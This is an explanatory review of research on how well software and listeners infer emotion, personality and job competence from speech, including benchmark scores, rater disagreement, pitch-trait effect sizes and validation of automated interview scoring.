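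The researchers then trained small classifiers on top of three large speech networks and tested them on 1,380 clips from new speakers. The best classifier identified the intended emotion 82.5 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven emotions. When the target was the listeners' most popular answer, the best score was 74.6 per cent. The listeners themselves identified the intended emotion 66.4 per cent of the time, but the classifier's higher score does not necessarily mean that software recognises emotion better than people do. The classifier had trained on 4,142 labelled examples from the same project, and had learned how the project's speakers followed this instruction. The researchers also picked the best version by its test results, which inflates its score somewhat.

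Listeners' answers were harder to predict mainly when listeners disagreed. A classifier trained on their most popular answers was right on 92 per cent of the unanimous clips and 48 per cent of the tied ones. For tied clips, the answer key used whichever of the tied emotions came first in a fixed list, so a model that always chose one of the two would be marked wrong about half the time.

An alternative is to train on all the votes. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the target becomes 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. This barely changed how often the models picked the most popular emotion (73.6 against 73.1 per cent), but it brought their probabilities much closer to the spread of votes. On a measure of distance where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 1.22 to 0.51. A model trained this way can show when listeners would probably disagree, which a single label hides. These results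 come from one collection of acted Italian speech, and another panel of five might have voted differently on the close cases.

El-Tawil and colleagues tested the remaining label, the felt emotion. Speakers rated their own arousal and valence straight after each of 273 monologues, and listeners rated the recordings. The two sets of ratings did not agree at all on arousal (a concordance correlation coefficient of −0.04, or −0.18 after averaging the listeners' ratings over each monologue) and agreed modestly on valence (0.30, or 0.35 after averaging).

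A model trained on listeners' ratings reproduces the gap between those ratings and what speakers report. The audio model scored 0.48 for arousal and 0.42 for valence against listeners' ratings, but 0.03 and 0.26 against the speakers' own. Even a model that imitated these listeners perfectly would have failed to predict the arousal that the speakers reported.

In a second collection, IEMOCAP, in which actors play out conversations, agreement between speakers and listeners was much higher, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. These speakers rated themselves later, while watching their own recordings. They probably agreed more with listeners because they were judging their performance much as an audience would.

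The researchers did find one condition in which prediction worked. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the content mattered personally to the speaker. Its predictions of valence reached 0.80 against the speakers' own reports when it gave the top rating, but were near zero when it gave a low one. The same model rated the importance and predicted the feeling, so it may partly have been selecting the cases that were easiest to predict. It also worked from the words, so the result does not support reading feelings from tone.

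### How much listeners disagree

Most labels for natural speech are listeners' impressions, and their quality depends on how well listeners agree. A common measure for categories is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In MSP-Podcast, at least five raters chose one of eight emotions, or supplied their own, for each of 267,905 short passages of speech. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.41. Two raters would get the same kappa if they gave the same emotion to half the clips and would have matched on 15 per cent by chance (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Busso and colleagues consider 0.41 high for natural speech with so many categories. For 48,180 passages, or 18 per cent, no single emotion received the most votes.

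The project used software to find emotional passages, because most podcast talk is fairly flat. For one test set, the researchers skipped this step and rated every passage of suitable length and quality. Kappa was only 0.29 for that set, which is probably the better guide to agreement on ordinary conversation.

Agreement between raters also varies by emotion. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) is based on recordings of 65 patients and relatives talking to clinicians. Kappa was 0.76 for happiness, 0.32 for sadness, 0.08 for fear and 0.01 for surprise. A clinic would presumably care most about fear, on which the raters agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

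Many researchers treat disagreement among raters as noise. They keep only the majority's label and often drop clips that have no majority. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, objects that this removes the hardest cases from both the training and test data. In experiments on four English collections, models trained on every rating did better than models trained on majority or most-popular labels, including on the conventional tests.

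Some disagreement between annotators comes from missing data. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, a study of written text, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) found that annotators differed partly because emotions overlap, partly because people draw the line between two emotions in different places, and partly because some annotators left items blank. These causes can all produce the same vote count.

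*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), also about text, warns against the common practice of treating human agreement as the highest score a machine could reach. A model can match the pooled answer of five people more often than one person matches another, because pooling removes individual quirks. Human agreement is still useful beside a machine's score because it indicates how well defined the right answer was.

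### Acted speech, natural speech and new collections

Machines recognise acted emotion much better than natural emotion. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 35 speech collections in 15 languages. Of these collections, 28 were acted and seven came from podcasts, television and other media. They adapted an audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, to each collection and scored it by macro-F1, a version of the F1 score that counts every emotion equally, however rare. The model averaged 66.0 out of 100 on the acted collections and 40.1 on the natural ones. It scored 99.9 on one acted English collection with four speakers.

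Acting is not the only reason for the gap, because the collections are also labelled differently. In 24 of the 28 acted collections, the only label is the emotion the speaker was supposed to perform, whereas all seven natural collections use listeners' impressions. The Italian study found that these impressions are harder to predict, even for the same recordings. Qwen2-Audio is a small model by current standards, so the absolute scores may be out of date, but larger networks would not necessarily do much better. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested 43 audio models from the past 15 years on natural speech and found that progress had levelled off after the arrival of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

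The most demanding recent public test was a 2025 Interspeech conference challenge that used MSP-Podcast. Contestants had to assign one of eight emotions to each passage of speech. The speakers were not in the training data, and the test set had equal numbers of passages for each emotion. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, the organisers' summary, reports that 93 research teams took part and attributes much of the best systems' success to combining audio with text.

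*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry for this task. The entry combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. Its accuracy was 43.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Training on the full spread of raters' votes helped, as it did for the Italian recordings. Replacing the votes with single labels lowered the component models' scores by about 8 per cent on average.

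The winning system's 43.2 per cent accuracy on eight equally common emotions corresponds to a kappa of 0.35 between its answers and the consensus label. Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 among the human raters on the final version of this test set. The comparison is rough, because the challenge used an earlier version. But the consensus is steadier than any one rater and should have been easier to match, so the best machine was clearly behind people.

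Busso and colleagues keep the test open through a public leaderboard. A newer competition, *MER 2026* (2026), uses video as well as sound and text. In its organisers' trial runs, sound was the best single source for identifying a speaker's emotion but a poor one for identifying the emotion of the person they were talking to.

Scores usually fall again when a model is tested on a collection made by other people. *SpEmoC* (2026) trained a system that used more than the voice on each of three collections labelled with the same seven emotions. The version trained on the paper's own collection reached a macro-F1 of 52.7 on that collection, but 26.6 and 17.1 on the other two. The version trained on MELD, a collection of television dialogue, scored 38.6 on MELD and 21.0 and 17.6 on the others. The version trained on the third collection scored only 12.7 even on its own material, which left little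 room for a drop.

Models trained on one kind of speech predict arousal in other kinds better than they predict valence. El-Tawil and colleagues trained an audio model on podcasts and measured its agreement with listeners. For arousal, it scored 0.65 on new podcast speakers, 0.61 on IEMOCAP's acted conversations and 0.48 on the monologues. For valence, the scores were 0.60, 0.45 and 0.42.

Some reported scores also make programs seem more accurate than they are. The clinic study reports an average accuracy of 85 to 87 per cent for its three programs, but this average scores each of the six emotions separately. A program that wrongly calls a sad patient neutral is marked wrong on "sad" and "neutral" but right on "angry", "happy", "afraid" and "surprised". An average of 85 to 87 per cent therefore means that the programs identified the right emotion in roughly 55 to 62 per cent of recordings.

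Current models do best on emotions that are easy to hear. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared seven audio models with expert listeners and found the closest agreement on high-arousal states such as teasing (an average rank correlation of 0.62) and anger (0.54), and much weaker agreement on quiet ones such as concentration. On the clips of frustrated and neutral speech, the majority judgement of ten listeners was correct 71% of the time, while the voice models were correct 48–50% of the time, no better than chance.

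### What a correct answer means

Call-centre software can work as designed and still mark a customer as angry who is not. If the software was trained on listeners' ratings, the mark means that most people who heard the clip would probably call it angry. If it was trained on actors, the mark means that the clip resembles recordings of people asked to sound angry. The customer may be hard of hearing, calling from a noisy street, or simply loud.

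A company that wants to know which of its agents sound curt only needs software that identifies how a voice sounds to listeners, while one that indexes old radio drama may want the emotion the actors intended. A manager who uses the same output to decide that an employee resents the work is making a claim about what the employee feels, and needs evidence that the output matches what employees themselves report. The European Union has banned most uses of software to infer workers' emotions.

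Even a claim about which emotion most listeners would hear needs evidence from the setting where the software will run. Raters could not agree on an emotion for nearly a fifth of the MSP-Podcast passages, so no such claim is true of them. In *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*, listeners could tell stressed speakers from calm ones, but found it harder to recognise anger, fear, disgust and sadness when the speakers were stressed. Emergency calls, job interviews and police interviews are all stressful, so accuracy measured on relaxed volunteers is likely to be higher than accuracy in those settings.

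## Judging personality from the voice

Personality traits, unlike emotions, are lasting by definition, so a trait that affects how someone speaks should show in more than one recording. Most research now describes personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five, which are extraversion (outgoing and talkative), agreeableness (kind and trusting), conscientiousness (organised and reliable), neuroticism (prone to worry, the opposite of emotional stability) and openness to experience (curious and inventive). Researchers have looked for personality in the voice for about ninety years, and have found it much easier to predict how other people will judge a speaker's personality than how the speaker will answer a personality questionnaire.

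Gordon Allport and Hadley Cantril began this research in 1934 with ten experiments on whether listeners could match voices to personalities. Rubio, Aguado and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis*, report that the listeners did well and agreed strongly with one another even when they were wrong. But much of the early evidence was thin. Stern, Schild and colleagues (2021), in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?*, note that Allport and Cantril based their description of extraverts as louder and more carefree speakers on three men. In 1958 Mallory and Miller linked especially high voices to introversion and low dominance, but did not make clear how many of their 372 participants had such voices. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s mostly studied what listeners infer, which doesn't require measuring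 the speaker's actual personality. Addington found in 1968 that impressions of extraversion went with speaking speed and variation in pitch. Scherer then measured both speakers' personalities and listeners' impressions in his study of simulated jurors. Listeners could judge the jurors' extraversion a little, but could not judge their emotional stability at all.

### Pitch and self-reported personality

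By 2021, Stern and colleagues could find no study that had compared voice measurements made with instruments with speakers' own descriptions of their personality. They ran one as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before they analysed the data. This makes it harder to pick out and publish only the striking results.

They pooled 11 existing datasets from Germany, Scotland, the United States and Canada, with 918 men and 1,299 women aged 18 to 56. Most participants had read a standard passage, counted to ten, said a list of vowels or spoken a set sentence. In only one dataset, of 165 men, had people talked about themselves. The questionnaires differed too, so the analysis covered 1,433 people for the Big Five, 988 for dominance and 2,004 for sociosexuality (how open someone is to sex without commitment). Using the program Praat, the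 researchers measured each speaker's average pitch and four lowest formants, and combined the formants into a single number called formant position. They then fitted this equation for each trait:

trait = a constant for each dataset + b₁ × pitch + b₂ × formant position + b₃ × sex + b₄ × age

The trait and voice measures were standardised, so b₁ is how many standard deviations a trait changes when pitch is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the equation stay the same.

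Stern and colleagues predicted that people with lower voices would describe themselves as more dominant, more extraverted, less agreeable and more sexually active outside committed relationships. The data supported every prediction except the one about agreeableness. Their analyses of the other traits were exploratory. The table gives their estimates for pitch, and its last column is explained below.

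| Self-reported trait | Estimate for pitch | 95% interval | Estimate rescaled to one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.27 | −0.45 to −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Extraversion | −0.23 | −0.38 to −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Sociosexual behaviour | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Openness | −0.17 | −0.32 to −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.06 |
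| Conscientiousness | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.13 | −0.01 |

Formants revealed even less. The estimates for formant position lay between −0.05 and 0.08 for every trait, and every interval included zero.

### How large the effect of pitch is

An estimate of −0.27 sounds considerable, but it depends on an unusual unit. The researchers standardised pitch over men and women together, and the average man and the average woman are about five standard deviations apart on the scale of variation within one sex. If half the speakers are men, each sex's average lies 2.5 of these units from the middle, and the standard deviation of the whole group is

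√(1² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.69

One standard deviation within a sex is therefore 1 ÷ 2.69 ≈ 0.37 of the unit in the study, and the estimate for dominance becomes −0.27 × 0.37 ≈ −0.10. Stern and colleagues do not make this conversion, but it is consistent with another of their results. Sex and pitch correlated at −0.93 in their data, so sex accounted for about 86.5 per cent of the variation in pitch, and the square root of the remaining 13.5 per cent is also 0.37.

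In the sample of young men described earlier, average pitch was about 120 Hz, with a standard deviation of about 15. A man who speaks at 105 Hz would therefore score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dominance than a man who speaks at 120 Hz, which is equivalent to 1.5 points on an IQ scale. An employer who guessed that everyone with a lower voice than is typical for their sex was above the median in dominance would be right about 53 per cent of the time.

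Even this may be an overestimate. When Stern and colleagues removed the effect of sex but did not adjust for age, formants or dataset, pitch correlated at −0.04 with dominance and −0.06 with extraversion. They called both links substantial because the 89 per cent intervals lay entirely outside a band from −0.1 to 0.1, which they had defined in advance as negligible. Within one sex, this band shrinks to about −0.04 to 0.04. An effect can fall outside it and still be useless for judging an individual, and the researchers call their effects small.

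Without adjustment for the speaker's sex, pitch correlated at 0.01 with dominance and 0.06 with extraversion, so software that ignored sex could infer almost nothing about either trait from pitch. Men had much deeper voices than women but did not describe themselves as more dominant, so a program that took a deep voice as a sign of dominance would wrongly rate most men as more dominant than most women.

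The link with extraversion may also be due to dominance, because people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (r = 0.51). When the researchers compared people with equal dominance scores, the estimate for extraversion shrank from −0.23 to −0.07, and its interval included zero. When they compared people with equal extraversion scores, the estimate for dominance shrank only to −0.14, though its interval also just included zero. Nobody knows why deeper-voiced people would be slightly more dominant. Testosterone might explain it, since men with more of it tend to have lower voices, but the evidence that it makes people describe themselves as dominant is weak. Another possibility is that anxious people tense their vocal folds when recorded, which raises their pitch.

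Listeners seem to use pitch in the wrong direction when they judge extraversion. *Acoustic correlates of perceived personality from Korean utterances* summarises earlier research in which listeners heard extraversion in voices that were higher, louder, faster and more varied, but the extraverts in Stern's data had slightly lower voices than other people of their sex. Listeners do use pitch in the right direction for dominance and neuroticism, since they tend to hear low voices as dominant and high ones as nervous, but the cue is too weak to help them much.

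The study tested only average pitch and formants, not pace, pauses or variation in pitch. The researchers also set all the recordings to the same loudness, which removed the cue most closely associated with extraversion among Scherer's jurors. Reading aloud or counting to ten gives talkative people little chance to show it. Self-reports are imperfect, and a speaker's friends might have given different answers. The results are good evidence that average pitch and formants are only very weakly related to personality, but a program that uses many more features of free speech could still do better.

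### Models trained on interviews

To test how well software judges personality, Hickman and colleagues recorded 1,073 people in mock job interviews that lasted between three and seven and a half minutes on average. In one group, 324 paid online workers talked about a personal experience, their views or their dream job. In a second, 432 students answered general questions about themselves, leadership and teamwork. In a third, 317 students answered questions designed to bring out each of the Big Five. The students and about half of the online workers completed a personality questionnaire, and at least three trained raters watched each video and scored the same traits.

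The researchers fitted a separate model for each trait, each group and each kind of label, 30 models in all, using the interviewee's words, voice and face. The average agreement mentioned earlier, 0.40 for models trained on interviewers' ratings and 0.12 for models trained on self-reports, was measured on held-out people from the same group. When they applied each model to the other groups, who had answered different questions, the averages were 0.37 and 0.07. The models trained on interviewers' ratings had therefore learned something about how interviewees come across that carried over to new questions, while those trained on self-reports had learned almost nothing that did.

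Extraversion accounts for much of the success. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of extraversion correlated with those ratings at 0.65 within a group and 0.64 in new groups, which is higher than the typical agreement between two interviewers. But the interviewers' ratings correlated at only 0.33 with the interviewees' self-reports. If the models capture nothing beyond what the interviewers noticed, their scores should correlate with self-reported extraversion at about 0.65 × 0.33, or 0.21.

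To see whether the scores were stable, Hickman and colleagues asked another 99 students to do the same interview twice, about 16 days apart on average. They also compared the first interview's score from one model with the second interview's score from a model trained on another group. This is roughly what would happen if a candidate applied to two companies that used different software.

| Trait | Self-report and interviewers' ratings | Same model twice, trained on interviewers' ratings | Two different models, trained on interviewers' ratings | Same model twice, trained on self-reports |
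|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

All the figures are correlations. If one model trained on interviewers' ratings judged a candidate emotionally stable, another such model would be about as likely to judge anyone else stable. Personality questionnaires are much more consistent, with correlations above 0.6 between scores taken six years apart.

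The most repeatable scores in the table are those for emotional stability from models trained on self-reports, at 0.76. In new groups, however, these scores agreed with people's own answers at only about 0.10, so the models were consistently measuring something other than what the questionnaire measures.

The interviewer-trained scores had some correlation with academic results. Among the 432 students, conscientiousness scores from models trained on the other two groups correlated at 0.11 and 0.21 with high-school grades, compared with 0.22 for the questionnaire. In the smaller student group, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.11 for the models and 0.25 for the questionnaire. For the ACT, a university admission test, the models' correlations were slightly higher than the questionnaire's, at 0.09 to 0.22 compared with 0.05 and 0.15. All three conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people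 who talked at length and used long words, so they may have measured verbal ability as much as diligence.

### How much of the score comes from the voice

These models also used words and the face, and for most traits the voice contributed little. Hickman and colleagues put all the features on the same scale and added up the weights that each model gave to words, voice and face. For extraversion, the voice had the largest share of the total weight, at 38 per cent, followed by words at 34 and the face at 28. For conscientiousness, words had 54 per cent, the voice 36 and the face 9. For agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, words had 80 to 87 per cent, leaving at most 20 per cent for the voice and face together.

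In all three groups, interviewees received higher extraversion scores if they said more words, spoke more loudly, had more peaks of loudness per second (a rough measure of speaking rate) and moved the corners of their mouths more variably, as people do when they smile on and off. Only loudness and the rate of loudness peaks are features of the voice. The weights also varied between groups, with words receiving 17.5 per cent of the weight for extraversion in one group and 60 per cent in another. These shares roughly indicate what a model relies on, but not how accurate a model would be with only the voice.

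Extraversion also comes through in words alone. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, had 374 people describe pictures aloud in a task designed to reveal personality, and scored only the transcripts. Extraversion was again the easiest trait to infer. A system meant to detect extraversion from the voice may therefore be responding to what people say, as a listener would.

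### Studies that report better results

Other studies have reported higher accuracy, often because they predicted observers' impressions of personality. Hickman and colleagues list six earlier studies of personality scoring from video, all of which used observers' ratings both to train and to test their models. In one, the software sorted 260 interviewees into high and low halves on each trait with an F1 score of about 0.80. The survey *Deep Personality Trait Recognition* describes a widely used collection of 640 speech clips from 322 speakers in French-language Swiss news broadcasts, rated by eleven judges who did not know French. This separated the sound from the words, but a model that reproduces those ratings has learned only how newsreaders and their guests sound to people who cannot understand them.

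Rubio and colleagues also used self-reports, and reported links several times stronger than Stern's. They interviewed 100 women for about seven minutes each and used openSMILE, the same program Hickman used, to extract 1,941 acoustic features from the answers to open questions. Each woman filled in a Big Five questionnaire. A friend or relative rated her on the same traits, as did an expert in personality assessment who watched the interview on video. Because all the participants were women, differences in pitch between the sexes could not distort the results.

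For each trait, the researchers picked the acoustic feature that correlated best with the women's own answers. In the first of two groups, these correlations ranged from 0.30 for conscientiousness to 0.47 for extraversion. But with 1,941 features and so few speakers, some features will correlate with a trait by luck. The paper gives the group sizes as 78 and 44. (These add up to 122, so either some women were in both groups or one of the figures is wrong.) If the features were all unrelated to personality and independent of one another, the best of them would still typically correlate with a given trait at about 0.4 among 78 people and about 0.5 among 44. Many of the features overlap, which would lower these values somewhat, but luck alone could produce most of what the researchers found.

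The second group was included to guard against this, and the findings did not replicate in it. Its strongest correlations, between 0.46 and 0.53, were higher than most in the first group, as chance would produce in a smaller sample. They also involved entirely different features. In the first group, extraversion correlated with a measure of how predictable the energy in certain frequency bands was, but in the second it correlated with high pitch. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find even a loose resemblance, and suggest that noise and a change of microphone between the groups may have contributed.

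They also trained models to sort the women into low, middle and high groups on each trait, fitting each model to 99 women and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy ranged from 43 per cent for self-reported conscientiousness to 60 per cent for the expert's ratings of extraversion. Always answering "middle" would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because that group contained half the women. For all five traits, the models predicted the expert's ratings more accurately than the women's own answers. The expert had watched the same interviews that the software analysed, whereas the women were describing their whole lives.

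Even these accuracies may be too high. Each model used the five features with the highest correlations, and the researchers' description suggests that they chose those features using data from all 100 women, including the woman left out for testing. People who knew the women judged them noticeably better than strangers did. Friends' and relatives' ratings correlated with the women's own answers at between 0.32 and 0.51 for every trait except openness. The expert's ratings correlated reliably with those answers only for extraversion (0.31) and conscientiousness (0.34).

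Better evidence would come from larger samples and independent tests. Rubio and colleagues cite 2022 work by Marrero and others in which vocal features accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in self-reported traits, a correlation of about 0.32. If that figure holds for new speakers and recording conditions, the voice carries more information than Stern's two measurements could pick up, but an employer using it would still place only about 60 per cent of people on the correct side of the median. Lukac (2024), in *Speech-based personality prediction using deep learning with acoustic and linguistic embeddings*, gathered questionnaires and speech from 2,045 people, enough to make chance matches much less of a problem. But his model combined sound with words, so its accuracy cannot be attributed to the voice alone.

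### The same speaker in two situations

Most of these studies recorded each person in a single setting, but people's manner varies between settings. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations in Dyadic Role-Play Scenarios* (Zhang, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 100 hospitality students in two role-plays. Each student was interviewed for an internship and also worked at a hotel reception desk, dealing with a hostile guest who disputed the bill. After feedback from professionals, 69 of them repeated both role-plays. Psychology students watched two-minute excerpts and rated each student's personality from 1 to 7.

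The students made quite different impressions in the two parts. Their average rating for agreeableness fell from 5.81 in the interview to 3.53 at the desk, and neuroticism rose from 2.92 to 4.11. Openness dropped slightly, from 4.52 to 4.19. Ratings hardly changed between the first and second sessions of the same part, except for agreeableness at the desk.

Two things weaken this result. Separate panels rated the two parts, five people for the interviews and three for the desk, so some of the difference may come from the raters. The gap in perceived stress, meant to confirm that the desk was harder, was small (4.06 against 3.82). A change in averages also does not by itself contradict the idea of lasting traits. If everyone seems two points less agreeable when a guest is shouting at them, the most agreeable student may still rank first.

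The tests of the software are more informative because they show whether the same vocal cues go with the same impressions. Louder students seemed more extraverted in the first interview (r = 0.52), but loudness had almost no connection with perceived extraversion at the desk (0.09). At the desk, louder students seemed less neurotic (−0.36), but loudness had almost no connection with perceived neuroticism in the interview (−0.08).

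Models trained on interviews predicted personality ratings poorly when the same students were at the desk. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the 88 features of the extended Geneva set. For extraversion, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.51 when it was trained and tested on different students from the first interview session. The correlation was 0.17 when they trained it on the interviews and tested it on the same students at the desk. Training on the first interview and testing on the second gave 0.41, so the model still worked on a new conversation of the same kind. For agreeableness, the correlation fell from 0.41 within the interviews to 0.11 at the desk. Predicting the average desk rating for every student would have been much more accurate than using the model, mainly because the model predicted that students would seem as agreeable as they had in the interviews.

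The best models, which used body movements as well as speech, explained 30 per cent of the variation in perceived extraversion. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported 37 per cent from the same recordings. All of these figures are uncertain because there were only 100 speakers.

Hickman's models carried over to new questions, but all his recordings were mock interviews, in which people have similar reasons to seem lively and capable. Zhang's students were in a different situation and had a different idea of how they ought to behave. Training software on interviews and then using it to score sales calls or complaints is more like Zhang's test than Hickman's.

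## Judging competence in job interviews

Employers interview applicants mainly to find out whether they can do the job, but an applicant's voice can make the same answer seem better or worse to a recruiter. Software can score answers without using the voice, as the best-documented scoring system does.

### What makes a voice sound competent

Listeners judge a stranger's voice quickly. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed research on trust in human and synthetic voices. In one study they cite, listeners formed an impression of dominance from 25 milliseconds of sound, about three vibrations of a typical man's vocal folds. Impressions of trustworthiness took longer, growing stronger up to about 800 milliseconds.

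Several studies in the review found that faster speakers seem more competent, credible and trustworthy. Taken together, the results for pitch alone are inconclusive. Results are clearer when researchers combine several vocal features and consider the listening situation. Few studies compared speakers and listeners of different ages or ethnic groups, so it is unclear how widely these patterns hold.

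Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, measured how much difference the voice makes when the words stay the same. They asked 18 business students to record a short pitch to the company they most wanted to work for. Visitors to a Chicago science museum acted as employers. Some watched a video of a student's pitch, some only heard it, and others read a transcript. All of them rated the student's competence, thoughtfulness and intelligence, each from −5 to 5, compared with an average candidate for that kind of job.

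Visitors who listened to the students gave them an average score of 0.91, while visitors who read the same words gave them −0.70. Listeners also rated their likelihood of hiring the student higher, at 4.34 out of 10 compared with 3.06 for readers. Seeing the student as well as hearing them made no measurable difference. The transcripts left out most fillers such as "um", so readers did not mark students down for those. In a second experiment, letters that the students had written themselves did no better than the transcripts.

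Schroeder and Epley then had four stage actors read the letters aloud. Listeners rated the students' intellect at about 2.3, compared with 1.4 from people who read the letters silently. Readings by ordinary museum visitors had a similar effect. In both cases the voice was not the student's, so listeners could not have learned from it how clever the student was.

Professionals reacted the same way. Among 39 recruiters from large companies, those who heard a student's pitch rated the student's intellect 5.63 out of 10, and those who read it gave 3.65. This experiment used only three students' pitches, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

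Schroeder and Epley's experiments show that speech gives the impression of a thoughtful mind. They conclude that it reveals one, but they did not measure how able the students were. If hearing candidates adds 1.6 points to every rating, their order stays the same, so hearing them also does not help an employer choose between them. It would help only if it raised the ratings of abler candidates more than those of the others.

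It does matter, though, if an employer hears some candidates and only reads about others. The students had expected employers to judge their spoken and written pitches about equally.

### Success that comes from other people's reactions

A voice can help someone succeed at work without revealing their ability. Suppose a study found that salespeople with low, steady voices sell more. They might sound steady because they know their products well, or customers might buy from them because they trust such voices. Both explanations predict the same correlation between voice and sales.

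An employer hiring for telephone sales might not care which is true, because winning customers over is part of the job. Choosing by voice could still be unfair to applicants whose accents customers dislike. The difference matters a great deal when hiring a bookkeeper. A voice that customers like doesn't help with keeping accounts, but a voice that reflected careful thinking might be a useful sign.

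To measure how a voice affects listeners, researchers can change the voice and keep everything else the same, as Schroeder and Epley did with their actors. Any change in the outcome must then come from people's reactions to the voice. To show that a voice reveals ability, researchers need an outcome that those reactions cannot influence, such as a written test score or the number of errors in a set of accounts.

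Supervisors' ratings, a common measure of job performance, are not independent of the voice, because supervisors hear their staff speak. If a manager believes that fast talkers are competent, a program that gives fast talkers higher scores will predict the manager's ratings even if fast talkers do no better work. This is a subtler form of criterion contamination, because it can occur even if the manager has never seen the program's scores.

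### A scoring system tested against job performance

HireVue, an American company, sells recorded video interviews and software to score them. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) tested the software's scoring in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had compared automated interview scores with performance at work.

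The researchers began with 15 competencies, including adaptability, composure, problem solving and communication. For most of these, they collected real applicants' answers to about seven interview questions, with roughly 300 answers to each question. Thirty trained raters scored the answers on a five-point scale with examples of stronger and weaker behaviour. At least two raters scored each answer, and their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.66.

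A speech recogniser then turned the answers into text. The software recorded which words each transcript contained, and a language network called RoBERTa converted the text into 768 numbers. For each competency, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the raters' scores from these features. They added a penalty for differences between demographic groups, which makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

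The software's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.66 on average, and at 0.55 to 0.74 for individual competencies. Random error in the ratings limits how closely any program could match them. The limit is √0.66, or about 0.81, by Spearman's formula, so the software came fairly close. When applicants answered questions on the same competency again, an average of 43 days later, their two scores correlated at 0.72, making them more stable than most of the personality scores from Hickman's mock interviews.

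The software was less successful at telling the competencies apart. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average. The software's communication scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for other competencies, higher than their correlation with the raters' communication scores. One reason is that the raters judged communication and the main competency from the same answer. But much of what the software measures may be a general skill at answering interview questions.

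To test criterion validity, Liff and colleagues obtained performance data on 1,124 people at five organisations. One group was 259 call-centre agents at a healthcare company, where customers had rated the agents' service. Another was maintenance workers who had answered a single question about safety when they applied, and whose supervisors rated them on a three-point scale after three months.

The correlation between interview scores and performance ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24. At that average, interview scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in performance and have a 58 per cent chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median.

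For comparison, Liff and colleagues cite an average of 0.32 for structured interviews rated by people, which would give a 60 per cent chance. That average comes from studies of other jobs. Nobody rated the interviews at the five organisations, so the study cannot show whether people would have predicted performance better from the same answers.

The correlation of 0.24 may be too low or too high. If an employer used the scores to hire, the lowest scorers were not hired and never received a performance rating, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers the correlation. On the other hand, the company was testing its own product, did not register its analysis plan in advance, and has not released the interviews.

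For an employer, 0.24 is the figure that matters, although a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.66.

### Why the company left out pitch and tone

Liff and colleagues excluded facial expressions and vocal features such as pitch, cadence and tone because they wanted to use only information relevant to the job. They cite research in which adding nonverbal behaviour widened score differences between groups, and research showing that some face-analysis systems work less well for people with darker skin. Applicants may also object to software that judges their expressions or gestures, and the legal risks were growing. They argue that employers should not use vocal or facial features to select staff until substantial evidence shows that the features improve prediction and have a negligible effect on group differences.

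Most of these reasons concern the face. Liff and colleagues did not compare models with and without the voice, so their results are not evidence that the voice is uninformative. But the software reached both 0.66 and 0.24 without using tone of voice, so a vendor that scores tone cannot cite these figures in support of its product. It would have to show that tone improves a model that already uses the words.

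Even so, a score calculated from text can depend on the voice. The raters watched videos, and a confident delivery may have influenced them despite instructions to judge only the content. Speech recognisers also make more errors with some speakers than with others, an issue raised in a complaint against HireVue and its client Intuit, a software company.

### Predicting cognitive ability from an interview

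In a later study, *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) did test whether the voice adds anything to the words. They trained models on mock video interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability and observers' impressions of the interviewee's intellect. What people said was the best predictor, and adding the voice or facial and other nonverbal behaviour did not improve the predictions. The researchers recommend using only words to assess cognitive ability.

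A vocal feature can be related to ability and still have no incremental validity. Suppose a score for an applicant's words correlates with tested ability at 0.40, and a score for the voice correlates with it at 0.20. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.50, perhaps because people who find words easily also pause less. In a regression that uses both, with every measure on the same scale, the weight given to the voice is

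(0.20 − 0.40 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0

An employer with only the voice score would have learned a little about ability. One who already had a transcript would learn nothing more.

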